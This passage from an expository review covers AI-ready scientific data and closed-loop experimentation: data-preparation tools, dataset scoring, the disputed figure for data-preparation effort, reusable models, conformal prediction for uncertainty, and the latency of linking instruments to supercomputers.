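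For climate data, REDI also maintained an efficiency of at least 95% on up to 100 nodes of Frontier, Oak Ridge's flagship supercomputer. An efficiency of 95% means that 100 workers finish about 95 times as fast as one. The team calls this result preliminary. A conference poster, Wilkinson, Shpilker and Brewer (2026), *REDI*, also reports speedups of 13.9 times for fusion and 27 to 30 times for proteins and materials, but efficiency can't be calculated from these figures without the number of workers.

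### Why an agent should call tested steps

A coding agent such as Claude Code can write a program to prepare a dataset. Wilkinson and colleagues object that the program may differ from one run to the next and usually leaves no record of what it did to the data. The agent may also normalise the data before splitting it, forget the test set or guess at a convention. In protein data, for example, one convention assigns the number 21 to a gap, a place where a protein lacks a building block that related proteins have. A programmer could easily assume 20. The wrong number would not crash the program, and the model would learn from corrupted data.

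REDI therefore offers its steps as a skill that an agent can call. The agent still decides what to prepare, but the gap number and the order of operations are in code that people have tested. The published evaluation covers the steps but does not compare agents that use REDI with agents that write their own code. In the river-basin experiment that Kuznetsov and colleagues recounted, validated tools greatly raised an agent's success rate, which gives the approach some independent support.

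When data is unfamiliar, REDI proposes a plan for a person to carry out. Its advice in tests was often sensible. For example, it warned against shuffling climate records in time or splitting catalyst data at random. But the team regards these plans as starting points, so a loop would still have to stop for a person when it reached a new type of data.

The poster makes a bolder claim, that REDI "makes AI-ready data a solved problem". Its main example is a US census file with 3.4 million people and 287 variables, which REDI prepared on a laptop in under three minutes. REDI filled all 150 million missing values, about 15% of the table. Whether that improved the data depends on why the values were missing. A survey may leave a small child's working hours blank because the question does not apply, and an invented number there would be worse than the blank. REDI also filled the gaps before splitting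 the file into three sets, which would leak information between them if the filled values came from averages over everyone. The sizes of the sets match a person-by-person split, so members of the same household probably ended up in both the training and the test data.

Lawrence describes how missing values hid a correlation in a project on malaria in Uganda. The researchers were looking for correlations between neighbouring districts, but for privacy they received health records only as regional totals. They found no correlation, and a doctoral student reported a negative result. Later the student and a colleague worked at a United Nations office where they could see the figures from each health centre, and they discovered that the totals came from data with missing values. If three clinics each see 40 patients and one sends no report, the total falls from 120 to 80 although the number of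 patients is the same. Once their model allowed for the gaps, the expected correlation appeared.

### Scoring readiness

In practice, people often judge by intuition whether data are ready for AI. For the *AI-Ready Data Pilot Project Report*, Sheridan, Schneider and Klein (2026) asked three data scientists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to assess three simple tables of data from different sciences, then interviewed them. The data scientists relied on intuition, guided mainly by how quickly they could get the raw data into their own machine-learning software. They also looked for data that a person could understand and for signs that somebody had taken care of the data. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but the study suggests why written definitions of readiness have had limited use. The laboratory has since turned the interviews into a list of requirements and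 tests.

Repositories such as ScienceDB, a Chinese archive that held more than 15 million datasets in January 2026, are too large to assess by intuition. Liu and colleagues built a system of AI agents to score datasets on governance, data quality, compatibility with AI models and usefulness for scientific reasoning. The system looks at a dataset's files and headers, selects the tests that apply, and finds or writes the code to run them. For a climate dataset, for example, it checks that temperatures are in kelvin.

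The team tried it on about 80 datasets from six areas of science. Among the best performers, governance and quality generally scored higher than the other two categories. This fits the difference between FAIR and AI-ready data, because publishers have had years to learn about licences and formats but less reason to think about what a model needs.

The system produced a complete report for 89% of the datasets, but for only 33% when the researchers switched off the part that checks and corrects its work. Nine specialists reviewed its output for 15 datasets and rated the accuracy of its scores 4.15 out of 5 on average. Because they were judging scores they had already seen, they were more likely to agree than if they had scored the datasets independently.

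An overall score can also hide a serious fault. One solar forecasting dataset scored 81.8 out of 100 overall despite receiving 0 for uniqueness, the test for duplicate records. The zero may reflect the test more than the data, because successive observations of the Sun naturally look alike. But if the duplicates are real, copies of the same record could end up in both the training and test data. A program choosing data for a loop should therefore check the individual scores as well as the total. The 80 datasets scored are a very small sample of 15 million, so scoring whole repositories remains an aim.

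### The experiments that failed

Closed loops also need records of failed experiments, which most archives lack. Chemists usually publish the recipe that worked and leave the earlier attempts in a notebook. If the published recipes all use temperatures of, say, 700 to 800 degrees, a model trained on them cannot distinguish whether 850 degrees fails or is untested.

The A-Lab campaign on sodium conductors shows the size of the gap. A model that predicted success for every recipe would have been right about all 524 recipes that the program started from, but about only 23 of the 78 samples that the A-Lab then made. A sample counted as a success if the wanted crystal was its main product. A lower success rate was to be expected because the A-Lab was deliberately trying new compositions, but no one could have estimated the size of the drop from a list of successes.

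None of the four definitions of AI-ready data requires a dataset to include failed experiments. The Open Data Institute comes closest by asking publishers to disclose when a category has few examples. Liu and colleagues score whether a dataset covers the relevant range of experimental conditions, but a dataset containing only successes could still score well if they came from a wide range of conditions.

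A useful archive record of a failed experiment includes what the laboratory intended, what it measured, and whether the equipment worked. A synthesis can fail because the compound is unstable, because the furnace was too cool, or because a robot dispensed the wrong powder. Only the first is evidence against the compound, and a model that treats all three alike will avoid good candidates. The analysis can also produce a false negative, as the Ugandan project shows.

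Robotic laboratories have an advantage in recording data because their software can log every attempt automatically. Sharing those logs outside the laboratory is harder. *PSDI Project Shows How Physical Sciences Data Can Be Made Ready* (Partridge and Day, 2026) describes existing data in the physical sciences as scattered across formats, repositories and research groups. Data from failed runs are presumably even harder to find, because researchers get little credit for them.

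### Does preparation really take 80% of the effort?

Papers on AI-ready data often begin with a striking figure for how much of a project goes into preparing data. Wilkinson and colleagues write that AI practitioners "consistently report" spending 70 to 80% of a project on this work, and cite Lawrence. Lawrence gives the figure as a rough estimate for a malaria project in Uganda, where assembling the data took "probably around 70-80% of the work". Lawrence presents the project as an anecdote and notes that quantitative evidence is lacking.

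The more general claim is older. *Tidy Data*, a paper by the statistician Hadley Wickham, introduces the 80% figure with "it is often said" and cites a 2003 book. A 2014 New York Times article gave a range of 50 to 80%, based on interviews and expert estimates.

CrowdFlower's *2016 Data Scientist report* is the survey most often cited as proof that data preparation takes up most of data scientists' time. CrowdFlower asked people which activity took the most time, not how many hours they spent on each. Of the respondents, 60% answered cleaning and organising data, and 19% answered collecting data. Those who answered cleaning could each have spent only a third of the week on it, as long as they spent less on any other activity. According to Guess in *Survey Shows Data Scientists Spend Most of Their Time Cleaning Data*, press coverage reported the numbers as 60% and 19% of working time and added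 them together. The survey had only about 80 respondents, and CrowdFlower sold data preparation services.

Later reports repeated the figure. When a member of a research-data mailing list asked for its source, Hellström (2020), in *Cost of Data Wrangling*, replied with a report that cited 75% from a 2013 survey, 80% from an MIT study, and 79% from CrowdFlower. In the same discussion, Bruno (2020) quoted the European Commission report behind the €10.2 billion estimate, which gives "up to 80%" as a rule of thumb without a clear source. Another member called the claim a bit of an urban myth.

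Surveys that asked about time directly give lower numbers. *Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data* (Dodds, 2020) cites a 2018 survey by the data-science site Kaggle in which gathering data took about 11% of a typical project and cleaning it took 15%. *Data Prep Still Dominates Data Scientists’ Time, Survey Finds* reports a 2020 survey by the software company Anaconda in which preparation was still the largest task. But visualisation and modelling together took more than half the time, so preparation took at most about 46%.

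Most of these respondents probably worked in business, and scientific data may be harder to prepare. Brewer and colleagues quote a 2019 workshop at which fusion researchers put the share at "upwards of 70%", though this too seems to be an impression rather than a measurement. Lawrence kept a rough log of one small job, making the titles and abstracts of 3,198 conference papers loadable into analysis software. Lawrence had planned to do it in idle hours over a weekend, but it took about six working days, even though every paper was already in electronic form and there were no privacy problems. The evidence supports the view that preparation is often the largest single task and that people underestimate it, but it does not support 70 to 80% as a typical share.

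Dodds also disputes that this time is wasted, because people find out what they can and cannot learn from a dataset by working with it. Software that prepares the data in three minutes removes much of that contact. The researchers in Uganda found the error in their totals only after seeing the clinics' own figures, and Lawrence concluded that there was "no substitute for directly looking at the data".

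## AI models that other people and machines can reuse and trust

A group can publish a model it has trained on well-prepared data, but other groups often cannot get the model to run. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights. To use it, people need code that loads the weights, the right versions of several software libraries, and input in exactly the same format as the training data. Reusing other groups' models "is a struggle", according to *Garden*, a Globus Labs web page about a project meant to make reuse easier. Even when a model runs, its results may be wrong for the user's data without any visible sign of error.

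### The 2022 criteria

Ravi and colleagues tried to deal with both problems by adapting the FAIR principles to trained models. They proposed marking a model pass or fail on each of the four principles.

| Principle | A model passes if | What the Argonne team provided |
|---|---|---|
| Findable | A DOI leads to full metadata, instructions, a small test set and the trained model | Three models, each with its own DOI |
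| Accessible | People and programs can download it or run it remotely, and the metadata remain if the model disappears | Both options, through an online model repository |
| Interoperable | It runs on different kinds of hardware, and its metadata use a common format | Runs on ordinary processors, graphics processors (GPUs) and SambaNova's AI chips |
| Reusable | Others can reproduce its stated performance, and its metrics indicate which data it can be trusted on | Worked examples, sample data and a measure of error |

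Full metadata for a model include the type and shape of its input and output, and the version of every library it depends on. When a model fails to run on someone else's computer, the usual reason is that this information is missing.

A pass may not show how much work was needed to achieve it. The team had packaged each model with all its software in a container, using the popular Docker format. Argonne's supercomputer did not accept Docker, which needs administrator rights, so the team had to convert every container to another format. The models were free to download, but only people with an approved account could run them on the supercomputer.

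The last criterion is the hardest to meet because it requires metrics that indicate whether a model suits data unlike its training data. Huerta and colleagues wrote after the 2022 workshop that the field lacked consistent metrics even for judging whether a model was properly FAIR. Ravi and colleagues used their peak-finding models to show how a group might satisfy all four criteria.

### The diffraction experiment

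Researchers use the positions of diffraction peaks, or Bragg peaks, to reconstruct how the crystals in a metal are arranged in three dimensions, so they need to locate each peak to within a fraction of a pixel. The Argonne team used a neural network called BraggNN to locate the peaks.

The experimenters turned a gold sample made of two crystals through a full circle in quarter-degree steps and recorded 1,440 frames. The 69,347 peaks in the published dataset come from these frames. BraggNN takes an 11-by-11-pixel image of a peak and returns the peak's horizontal and vertical position. The team trained it on 55,478 peaks, which took about two hours on one GPU. They used another 6,000 to decide when to stop training, before the network began to memorise its examples, and kept the remaining 7,869 for testing.

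The team made three versions of the model. The baseline used PyTorch, a common framework for building neural networks. For the second, the team converted the trained baseline with TensorRT, Nvidia software that speeds up a network by merging some layers and using less precise arithmetic where it can. For the third, the team trained the same design on SambaNova's chips.

Ravi and colleagues measured error as the straight-line distance between the predicted and true positions. All three versions placed 95% of peaks within 0.688 pixels of the true position. The mean error was about 0.21 pixels, or 42 micrometres on the detector, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 pixels. Running the models remotely through the repository gave consistent results, and testers outside the development team reproduced them by following a notebook.

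The experiment is good evidence that the models were portable. The agreement between versions is weaker evidence that the positions were right, because the TensorRT version is the PyTorch network in another form and the SambaNova version was trained on the same images.

The accuracy figures are open to doubt because they come from the 13,799 peaks that may have been training images. Even if that description is a mistake and these are the peaks the team held back, the team had used 6,000 of those to help decide when to stop training, so only the other 7,869 were entirely new to the network. All the peaks came from one scan of one piece of gold. The system only ran inference, so the experiment did not test the models in a closed loop.

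### Why an average error is not enough

If 5% of predictions are off by more than 0.688 pixels, a scan like Argonne's contains about 3,500 peaks with errors that large, and the average error can't be used to identify them. The team described the distance between predicted and true positions as a way to quantify uncertainty, but calculating it requires the true position, which a loop doesn't have when it reads a new image. On a sample of bent or strained metal, where peaks can smear and overlap, BraggNN would still return two numbers for every image, the coordinates of the predicted position.

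A closed loop needs an estimate of uncertainty for each new prediction. One common way to get it is to train several copies of a model, called an ensemble, each from a different random start or on a different part of the data. Suppose five copies predict conductivities of 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 for one recipe, and 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 for another. Both sets average 5, but the second prediction deserves much less trust because the copies disagree more.

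Ensembles are easy to build and often useful, but all the copies have the same gaps in their training data, so they can all give the same wrong answer. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues point out in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022) that neither ensembles nor networks that learn to estimate their own uncertainty have a formal guarantee. If an ensemble gives a margin of 0.2, nothing guarantees how often the true value falls within it.

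### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction provides such an assurance, under one important condition. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the method for any trained model. The user sets aside some labelled cases that the model has never seen, called the calibration set, and records the size of the model's error on each. The user also chooses α, the acceptable share of misses. With n calibration cases:

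k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

q = the kth smallest calibration error

interval for a new case = prediction ± q

Suppose nine calibration errors, sorted by size, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5. For intervals that contain the true value at least 80% of the time, α is 0.2 and k is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth smallest error is 0.9, so the interval for a new prediction of 5.0 runs from 4.1 to 5.9.

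This reasoning doesn't depend on how the model works. If the new case comes from the same source as the nine others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, which means it is no larger than 0.9. The guarantee is the same for a bad model as for a good one, but the bad model's intervals are wider. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration cases. With only nine, k would be 10, and the calibration set has no tenth error, so the interval would have to be infinite.

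Argonne's figure of 0.688 pixels is very close to what this calculation would give. If the network was not trained on the 13,799 peaks, a circle of that radius around the next predicted position would contain the true position about 95% of the time, as long as the next peak came from the same kind of sample. If the network was trained on them, the circle is probably too small.

In this simple form, every prediction gets the same margin, whether the image is sharp or blurred. Angelopoulos and Bates describe how to vary the margin by combining conformal prediction with a rougher estimate of uncertainty, such as the spread of an ensemble. The user divides each calibration error by the spread for that case before ranking the errors, then multiplies q by the new case's spread to get its margin. If q is 2, a prediction with a spread of 0.1 gets a margin of 0.2, and one with a spread of 0.5 gets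 a margin of 1.

The guarantee is also only an average over cases. A method that is always right about 90 ordinary materials and always wrong about 10 strange ones still achieves 90%. This is a problem for discovery, because the strange materials are often the interesting ones. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that a guarantee for each particular input is impossible without further assumptions about the data.

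### When the loop picks its own inputs

According to *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026), the guarantee depends on the calibration cases and the new case being exchangeable, not on the model being correct. Exchangeable means that shuffling the order of the cases would make no statistical difference. A closed loop breaks this condition by choosing what to test.

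Choosing the recipe with the highest prediction partly selects for large errors, so a model's error bars can be right for most recipes and wrong for the ones a closed loop tests. Suppose that 100 untested recipes all have a true conductivity between 3 and 5, and that the model's predictions are within 1 of the truth for 95 of them and 10 too high for the other five. The prediction plus or minus 1 contains the true value for 95% of the recipes. But a loop searching for the best conductor will pick the recipe with the highest prediction, which has to be one of the five bad ones, and its true value will fall outside the interval. Retraining on the failed sample may help, but the loop will then pick the recipe the new model rates highest, which may be another overestimate.

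Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift. Past data influence which input comes next, while the relation between an input and its result stays the same. Their correction gives each calibration error a weight:

weight = probability that the loop would pick this input ÷ probability of this input in the original data

If unusual recipes made up 10% of the original data but the loop picks them half the time, each has a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. An ordinary recipe has a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, so an error on an unusual recipe counts nine times as much. The program then adds up the weights, from the smallest error to the largest, and sets q to the error at which the total reaches the required share, such as 90%. The new recipe also has a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. If the new recipe is so unusual that it holds more than 10% of the total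 weight, the 90% interval is infinite. This is useful in a loop because it shows where the existing data cannot support a prediction.

The team tried the method on fluorescent proteins. Earlier researchers had measured the brightness of all 8,192 possible mixtures of two proteins that differ at 13 positions. Fannjiang and colleagues could therefore train a model on as few as 96 mixtures, have it design a bright protein, and look up that protein's actual brightness. The exact version of the method takes a lot of computation because the weights depend on which data trained the model. With 96 training examples and a grid of 111 possible brightness values, calculating one interval directly would mean training 10,767 models. For some simple kinds of model, a shortcut reduces this to 97. Using a separate calibration set makes the calculation easier still, but leaves fewer examples for training.

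The correction suits proteins because researchers often generate the first batch by random mutation, so they know the probability of each sequence. Nobody knows the probability that chemists would have published a given furnace recipe, so the program would have to estimate it. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) reports a test in which estimated ratios gave nearly the same coverage as exact ones. Estimation doesn't help if the original data could never have included germanium, because the weight of a germanium recipe would then involve dividing by zero and the guarantee would not apply.

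A loop also makes many choices in a row, and the shift in the data can grow with each one. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, proved that a weighted version of conformal prediction can in principle handle data collected this way. The general formula requires the probability of every possible ordering of the data, and there are 3.6 million orderings for ten points and more than two billion billion for twenty. For loops whose choice rule is known, the researchers derived versions that a computer can manage. In simulated protein design and active learning, where a model chooses the data it will learn from, these versions maintained their target coverage while the leading alternatives fell short.

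Prinster and colleagues contrast their approach with adaptive methods, which widen the intervals after a miss and narrow them after successes. Adaptive methods need no probabilities, but their guarantee holds mainly over the long run. Such a guarantee is of little use in a campaign as short as the A-Lab's main one on sodium conductors, which had 78 samples.

The weighted methods still assume that the same input keeps giving the same range of results. A drifting detector or an impure batch of powder breaks that assumption, and the weights cannot correct for it. A simple safeguard is for the loop to count how many results fall within its predicted intervals. If its 90% intervals have contained only 60% of the last fifty results, something is wrong with the model, the weights or the laboratory, and a person should investigate before the next sample goes into the furnace.

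### Registries, and agents that use them

Running someone else's model has become much easier since 2022. Garden, which grew out of the same circle of researchers as the Argonne work, publishes models that people can run with one line of code, in the cloud or on a supercomputer. Blaiszik (2025) reported in *Announcing Garden* that the collection had more than 100 models. According to Garden's documentation, each entry can include the weights, the code that calls them, the training data and the related papers.

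The first models Blaiszik highlights, including MACE, MatterSim and SevenNet, stand in for slow quantum-mechanical calculations. They predict a material's energy and the forces on each atom from the positions of its atoms. Such models are increasingly foundation models, which users can apply to a new material or adapt with a little extra data. Garden gives them all the same input and output format, so a chemist can compare their accuracy and computing needs before choosing one. A chemist can also run several on the same crystal and treat disagreement as a warning, although models with overlapping training data may make the same mistakes.

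Benchmarks in a registry have the same limitation as the Argonne error figure because they measure how a model did on known cases. A group that wants intervals for its own materials still has to measure some of those materials and use the results for calibration.

There is less agreement on how to help people find the right model. Gesese, Chen and Zoubia (2025) describe models scattered across GitHub, Hugging Face, Zenodo and OpenML, and compare metadata standards that might describe them consistently. Several standards now exist, including a vocabulary from a Research Data Alliance task force (Castro, Garijo and colleagues (2024), in *FAIR4ML-schema*) and version 3 of Interoperable Europe's own profile, released in September 2025. In the life sciences, the DOME Registry credits people on their public research profiles for registering a model. According to the Becker Medical Library, at least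 one journal requires an entry before publication. This requirement will probably make more models findable than another vocabulary would, because it gives authors a reason to register them.

Good descriptions of models matter more when agents use them. An agent can easily use a model that runs as a function with fixed inputs and outputs, for example by sending atomic positions and getting back an energy. But it may pass an absurd energy on to the next step, where a chemist might have questioned it. A function meant for agents should therefore return an interval with each prediction and a warning when the input is far from the training data. It should also return the model's version, so that someone can later identify the results affected by a faulty version.

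### The Energy Department's open-weight models

The US Department of Energy wants shared models for its own laboratories. According to a department fact sheet, a team with members from all 17 national laboratories is building a library of "mission-ready models and high-assurance agents". In summer 2026 the department also began a programme of open-weight foundation models for science, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

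The first is Genesis-Science-1, a language model that the Department of Energy is developing with the American company Arcee. Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a model with on the order of a trillion parameters. In July, Arcee promised to release the weights and a technical report before the end of the year. The developers plan to train the model on reconstructions of real research projects, including old code, conflicting logs and half-finished simulations. According to the department's *About Genesis-Science-1*, the surrounding software will record every prompt, tool call, code change and dataset in a run, and people will approve decisions about safety, publication and the use of resources.

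The Department of Energy (2026) asks for "transparent provenance" from organisations that offer it models. It is less clear how much outsiders will be able to check, because contributors of training material set the terms for its use, and some of it may stay private even though the weights are public. A laboratory could then run the model freely but could not check whether a test question had been in the training data. The department is also collecting held-out evaluations, which would help if they stay out of training.

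A model with open weights can still require a lot of hardware to run. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes of memory. The larger nodes of the supercomputer that Argonne used in 2022 had 640 gigabytes of GPU memory each, so running the model would take at least four of them.

### Can closed models support reproducible science?

Many of the most capable models are closed. Users query them over the internet, and the company that keeps the weights can change or withdraw them. Closed models have still been used for scientific discovery. Coscientist planned and ran its reactions with GPT-4, and agents built on GPT-5 directed the A-Lab's search for lithium conductors. When Reflection AI, another American developer of open-weight models, agreed to supply the national laboratories, Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) included the claim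 that "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model." These examples show that the claim is wrong if taken literally, and Reflection and Arcee both have a commercial interest in it.

How much a closed model matters depends on what other people need to reproduce. If an agent proposes a new lithium conductor, another laboratory can make the compound and measure it without using any AI, even if the model is no longer available. Claims about the agents themselves are harder to check. The obvious way to test whether the A-Lab agents' success rate rose by luck is to run the same agents again, but if the company has since replaced GPT-5, a new campaign would test different agents.

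Closed models cause the most trouble when their output is the measurement. Chen and Pai's tool, for example, uses language models to score how FAIR a dataset is. If the model changes, scores from different years may not be comparable, and a researcher could mistake a change in the model for a change in the data. Conformal prediction has the same problem because its calibration errors belong to one fixed model. If a provider updates that model without notice, the intervals lose their guarantee and the user cannot tell.

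Researchers can reduce these risks without giving up closed models. They can record the exact model version, the settings, and every prompt and answer, and repeat the important steps with an open model to see whether the conclusion changes. They can also regularly rerun a small set of calibration cases to detect changes in the model. A complete log lets others inspect what the model did, but they can't ask the model new questions once it is no longer available.

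An open-weight model is the safer choice for work that depends on the model's own output over several years. The Department of Energy wants such models partly because it can "preserve a specific version for years" and run them inside its own infrastructure. It acknowledges that open weights do not replace evaluations, access controls and audit logs. Open models may also be less capable, since even Arcee calls many closed American systems "superb". A laboratory could reasonably use the strongest closed model to suggest experiments, since a physical test will follow anyway, and a preserved open model to score the results.

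## Connecting instruments, data stores and supercomputers

A model on a supercomputer helps a running experiment only if it receives the instrument's data and returns a result in time. The instrument, data store and computer often belong to different institutions, each with its own accounts, software and rules. A request therefore passes through several systems, any of which can delay it.

### One request, from detector to answer

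The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley is a synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator that supplies X-rays to dozens of experimental stations called beamlines. At one beamline, a detector photographs a rotating sample from many angles, and software reconstructs the sample's interior in three dimensions. *Accelerating Advanced Light Source Science Through Multi-Facility HPC Workflows* (Abramov, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how this reconstruction is sent to Argonne and to the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley. The Argonne workflow uses Globus, a platform for moving research data and running programs on distant computers.

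A three-minute scan usually produces 20 to 30 gigabytes of images. A program at the beamline checks each frame's metadata and writes the frames to a file. Once the file is complete, Globus Transfer copies it to Argonne's storage, and the beamline's software uses Globus Compute to run the reconstruction.

Globus Compute, formerly called funcX, is the service that Ravi and colleagues used for their peak-finding models in 2022. A researcher registers a function with the service, which can then run it on any computer that has an "endpoint", a program that receives work for that machine. *Addressing Reproducibility Challenges in HPC with Continuous Integration* (2025) explains that the endpoint opens the connection to the Globus cloud service from inside the supercomputing centre. The centre therefore does not have to accept connections from outside computers.

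The request must also pass an identity check. Globus uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program present a temporary token in place of the user's password. An endpoint that serves many people matches each Globus identity to an account on the supercomputer. The outside testers of the 2022 models had to use their own allocations of Argonne computing time. Ravi and colleagues suggested creating a group that other researchers could apply to join.

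The endpoint then requests one or more nodes from the scheduler, the program that allocates a supercomputer's processors. A node is one of the separate computers that make up the supercomputer. The endpoint can keep its nodes for a while and send them one task after another, which is called a pilot job. If a hundred images arrive in that time, only the first has to wait for a node.

The node also needs the right software, which usually comes in a container. The 2022 team could not use its Docker containers because Docker requires administrator (root) privileges. On a machine shared by many research groups, a user with root privileges could read or delete everyone else's files. Argonne instead supports Apptainer (formerly Singularity), which gives users no extra privileges on the host computer. After converting the containers, the team registered each one with funcX, together with the function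 that runs the model. An authorised request could then start the model without anyone logging in to set it up.

For the Berkeley scan, the reconstruction adds another 40 to 60 gigabytes. The software copies the results back to the beamline and enters the metadata in a catalogue. The whole process takes 20 to 30 minutes. The team freezes the container versions during an experiment so that software updates can't cause differences between scans from the same session.

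### Why supercomputers have queues

Supercomputers are expensive, and centres justify the expense partly by keeping them busy. *Interactive and Urgent HPC* (Reuther, Arndt and colleagues, 2026) reports that utilisation above 95% is common. Centres achieve this with batch queues. A user requests a number of processors and a maximum running time, and the job waits, for anywhere from minutes to weeks, until the scheduler finds room for it. A long queue helps the scheduler fill gaps because it has more jobs to choose from.

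A wait before a job starts matters little for a long simulation. A six-hour wait adds about 8% to the time needed for a three-day simulation, but it makes the answer from a three-minute analysis take 121 times as long. By then the sample may have changed, or the visiting scientists' time at the beamline may be over.

Waits are also hard to predict, partly because users state the longest time a job could take, not the time they expect. The number of waiting jobs doesn't reliably predict the wait either. *Diamond Agent* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) monitored four American supercomputers for 27 hours. One had a median of 823 jobs waiting but 35 accelerator chips free, while part of another had fewer jobs waiting and only one chip free.

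Users can lengthen their own waits by submitting jobs in bursts. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026) analysed about 175,000 jobs from two separate weeks on Jean Zay, a French supercomputer. For more than 40% of the jobs, the wait depended on the job's place in a burst. A closed loop that submits 200 candidates at once could run into the same problem.

Requesting more processors can also delay the result. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, a job on 64 processor cores finished 42 seconds after submission. The same job on 128 cores ran faster but took 2,029 seconds in all, because it spent 2,012 of them in the queue.

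### A time budget

The time to an answer is a simple sum:

time to answer = data transfer + queue + start-up + calculation + return of the result

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so it takes 80 seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second and 800 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. The table also includes a six-hour queue and a three-minute calculation, but not start-up time or the time to return a small result.

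| Step | 100-gigabit link | 10-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of 1 terabyte | 80 seconds | 800 seconds |
| Queue | 21,600 seconds | 21,600 seconds |
| Calculation | 180 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Total | 6 hours 4 minutes | 6 hours 16 minutes |

The faster network saves 12 minutes out of more than six hours. Without the queue, the total would be about 4 minutes on the faster network and 16 on the slower one, and the upgrade would be well worth making.

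Real transfers are often slower than the link allows. Rogers, Coffee and colleagues (2025), in *The LCLStream Ecosystem for Multi-Institutional Dataset Exploration*, streamed data from the X-ray laser at SLAC, a national laboratory in California, to Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The limit was usually how fast SLAC's computers could read and format the data, about 1 to 3 gigabytes per second, whereas a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry 12.5 gigabytes per second. At 2 gigabytes per second, a terabyte takes more than eight minutes even over such a link. Distance hardly matters, since a signal made the round trip between the two laboratories in about 35 milliseconds.

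Some detectors produce data faster than a network link can carry it. An electron detector that the Molecular Foundry (2024) in Berkeley connected to NERSC produces 700 gigabytes in 15 seconds. Sending that much over a single 100-gigabit-per-second link would take at least 56 seconds, so a continuous experiment would need more links or a way to shrink the data first.

### Avoiding the queue, and who pays

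A centre can reserve nodes for an experiment. Argonne has set up on-demand queues with dedicated nodes for its synchrotron, the Advanced Photon Source (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, *Data analysis at the speed of light source experiments*). Other users lose those nodes even when the experiment isn't using them. If a two-minute analysis runs every ten minutes, its node sits idle 80% of the time. Reuther and colleagues report that centres can usually satisfy most interactive users by setting aside less than 10% of their nodes, though people in the field still debate whether that is enough.

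Preemption wastes less capacity, because ordinary jobs fill the nodes until an urgent one interrupts them. *Enabling Seamless Transitions from Experimental to Production HPC for Interactive Workflows* (Etz, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this on an Oak Ridge test system. Administrators raise one group's priority during its scheduled experiment, so its jobs start immediately and no node has to stand empty beforehand. The owner of an interrupted job loses the work done since the job last saved its state. For a job on 100 nodes that last saved 50 minutes earlier, that is about 83 node-hours. Some centres offer lower charges or better priority to users who accept this risk. At the computing centre in Göttingen, Germany, few users have taken up preemptible jobs, and the staff are looking for better incentives.

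Processing data beside the instrument avoids the queue at a distant supercomputer. SLAC's own cluster reconstructs the shape of the laboratory's electron beam in about six minutes, according to *Autonomous operation of the DIAG0 diagnostic line for 6D phase-space monitoring* (2026). At another SLAC station, chips next to the detectors pick out electron arrivals from the raw signal before passing the data on. Local processing uses no time on the national supercomputers, but the laboratory has to buy and maintain equipment that may be idle when the accelerator is off. Reducing the data early can also discard information that a later analysis needs.

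A smaller model leaves more of the machine for other people. *FIRST* (2025), which describes a shared service for running AI models at Argonne, gives the example of a node with eight GPUs, where a model with 70 billion parameters might occupy six and two models with 7 and 8 billion share the other two. A smaller model may be less accurate, however, which mostly affects the experiment using it.

The Berkeley beamline processes each scan twice to get both speed and quality. As the detector records each frame, the beamline also sends it straight to the memory of a NERSC node, without first writing it to a file. Scientists see three slices through the sample less than ten seconds after the scan ends. The slower, file-based route uses more careful algorithms and produces the version they keep.

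### Experiments steered by remote computing

The DIII-D fusion reactor in California produces short pulses of plasma, called shots, typically 10 to 15 minutes apart, according to NERSC. Researchers who want to use one shot to adjust the next must finish their analysis within that gap. A program called CAKE reconstructs the state of the plasma from the reactor's sensor data. NERSC's *Superfacility Collaboration Speeds Nuclear Fusion Research* reports that engineers cut CAKE's time on a benchmark case from 60 minutes to 11, which is fast enough for a 15-minute gap but slightly too slow for a 10-minute one.

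The measured times below, most of them from 2025 and 2026, come from experiments that send data to a larger computer.

| Experiment | Computer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray imaging at the Advanced Light Source (Abramov and colleagues) | NERSC, by streaming | Under 10 seconds after the scan |
| The same beamline | NERSC and Argonne, by file | 20 to 30 minutes |
| Crystallography at SLAC's X-ray laser (Rogers and colleagues) | Oak Ridge test cluster | 15 to 25 seconds from collection to processing |
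| Motion in soft materials at the Advanced Photon Source (ALCF) | Argonne's Polaris | Under 3 minutes |
| Electron-beam monitoring at SLAC | On-site cluster | About 6 minutes |
| Plasma reconstruction at DIII-D, 2024 (NERSC) | NERSC's Perlmutter | 11 minutes in a benchmark |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because some cover the whole trip and others only the calculation, but they show that remote computing is fast enough to guide many experiments. At the Advanced Photon Source, a team from MIT had previously tried to measure materials with reversible chemical bonds, but could not analyse the data until after the experiment. The X-rays had damaged some samples, and others had given too weak a signal. With results in under three minutes, the team could test each sample's stability and adjust the exposure before continuing.

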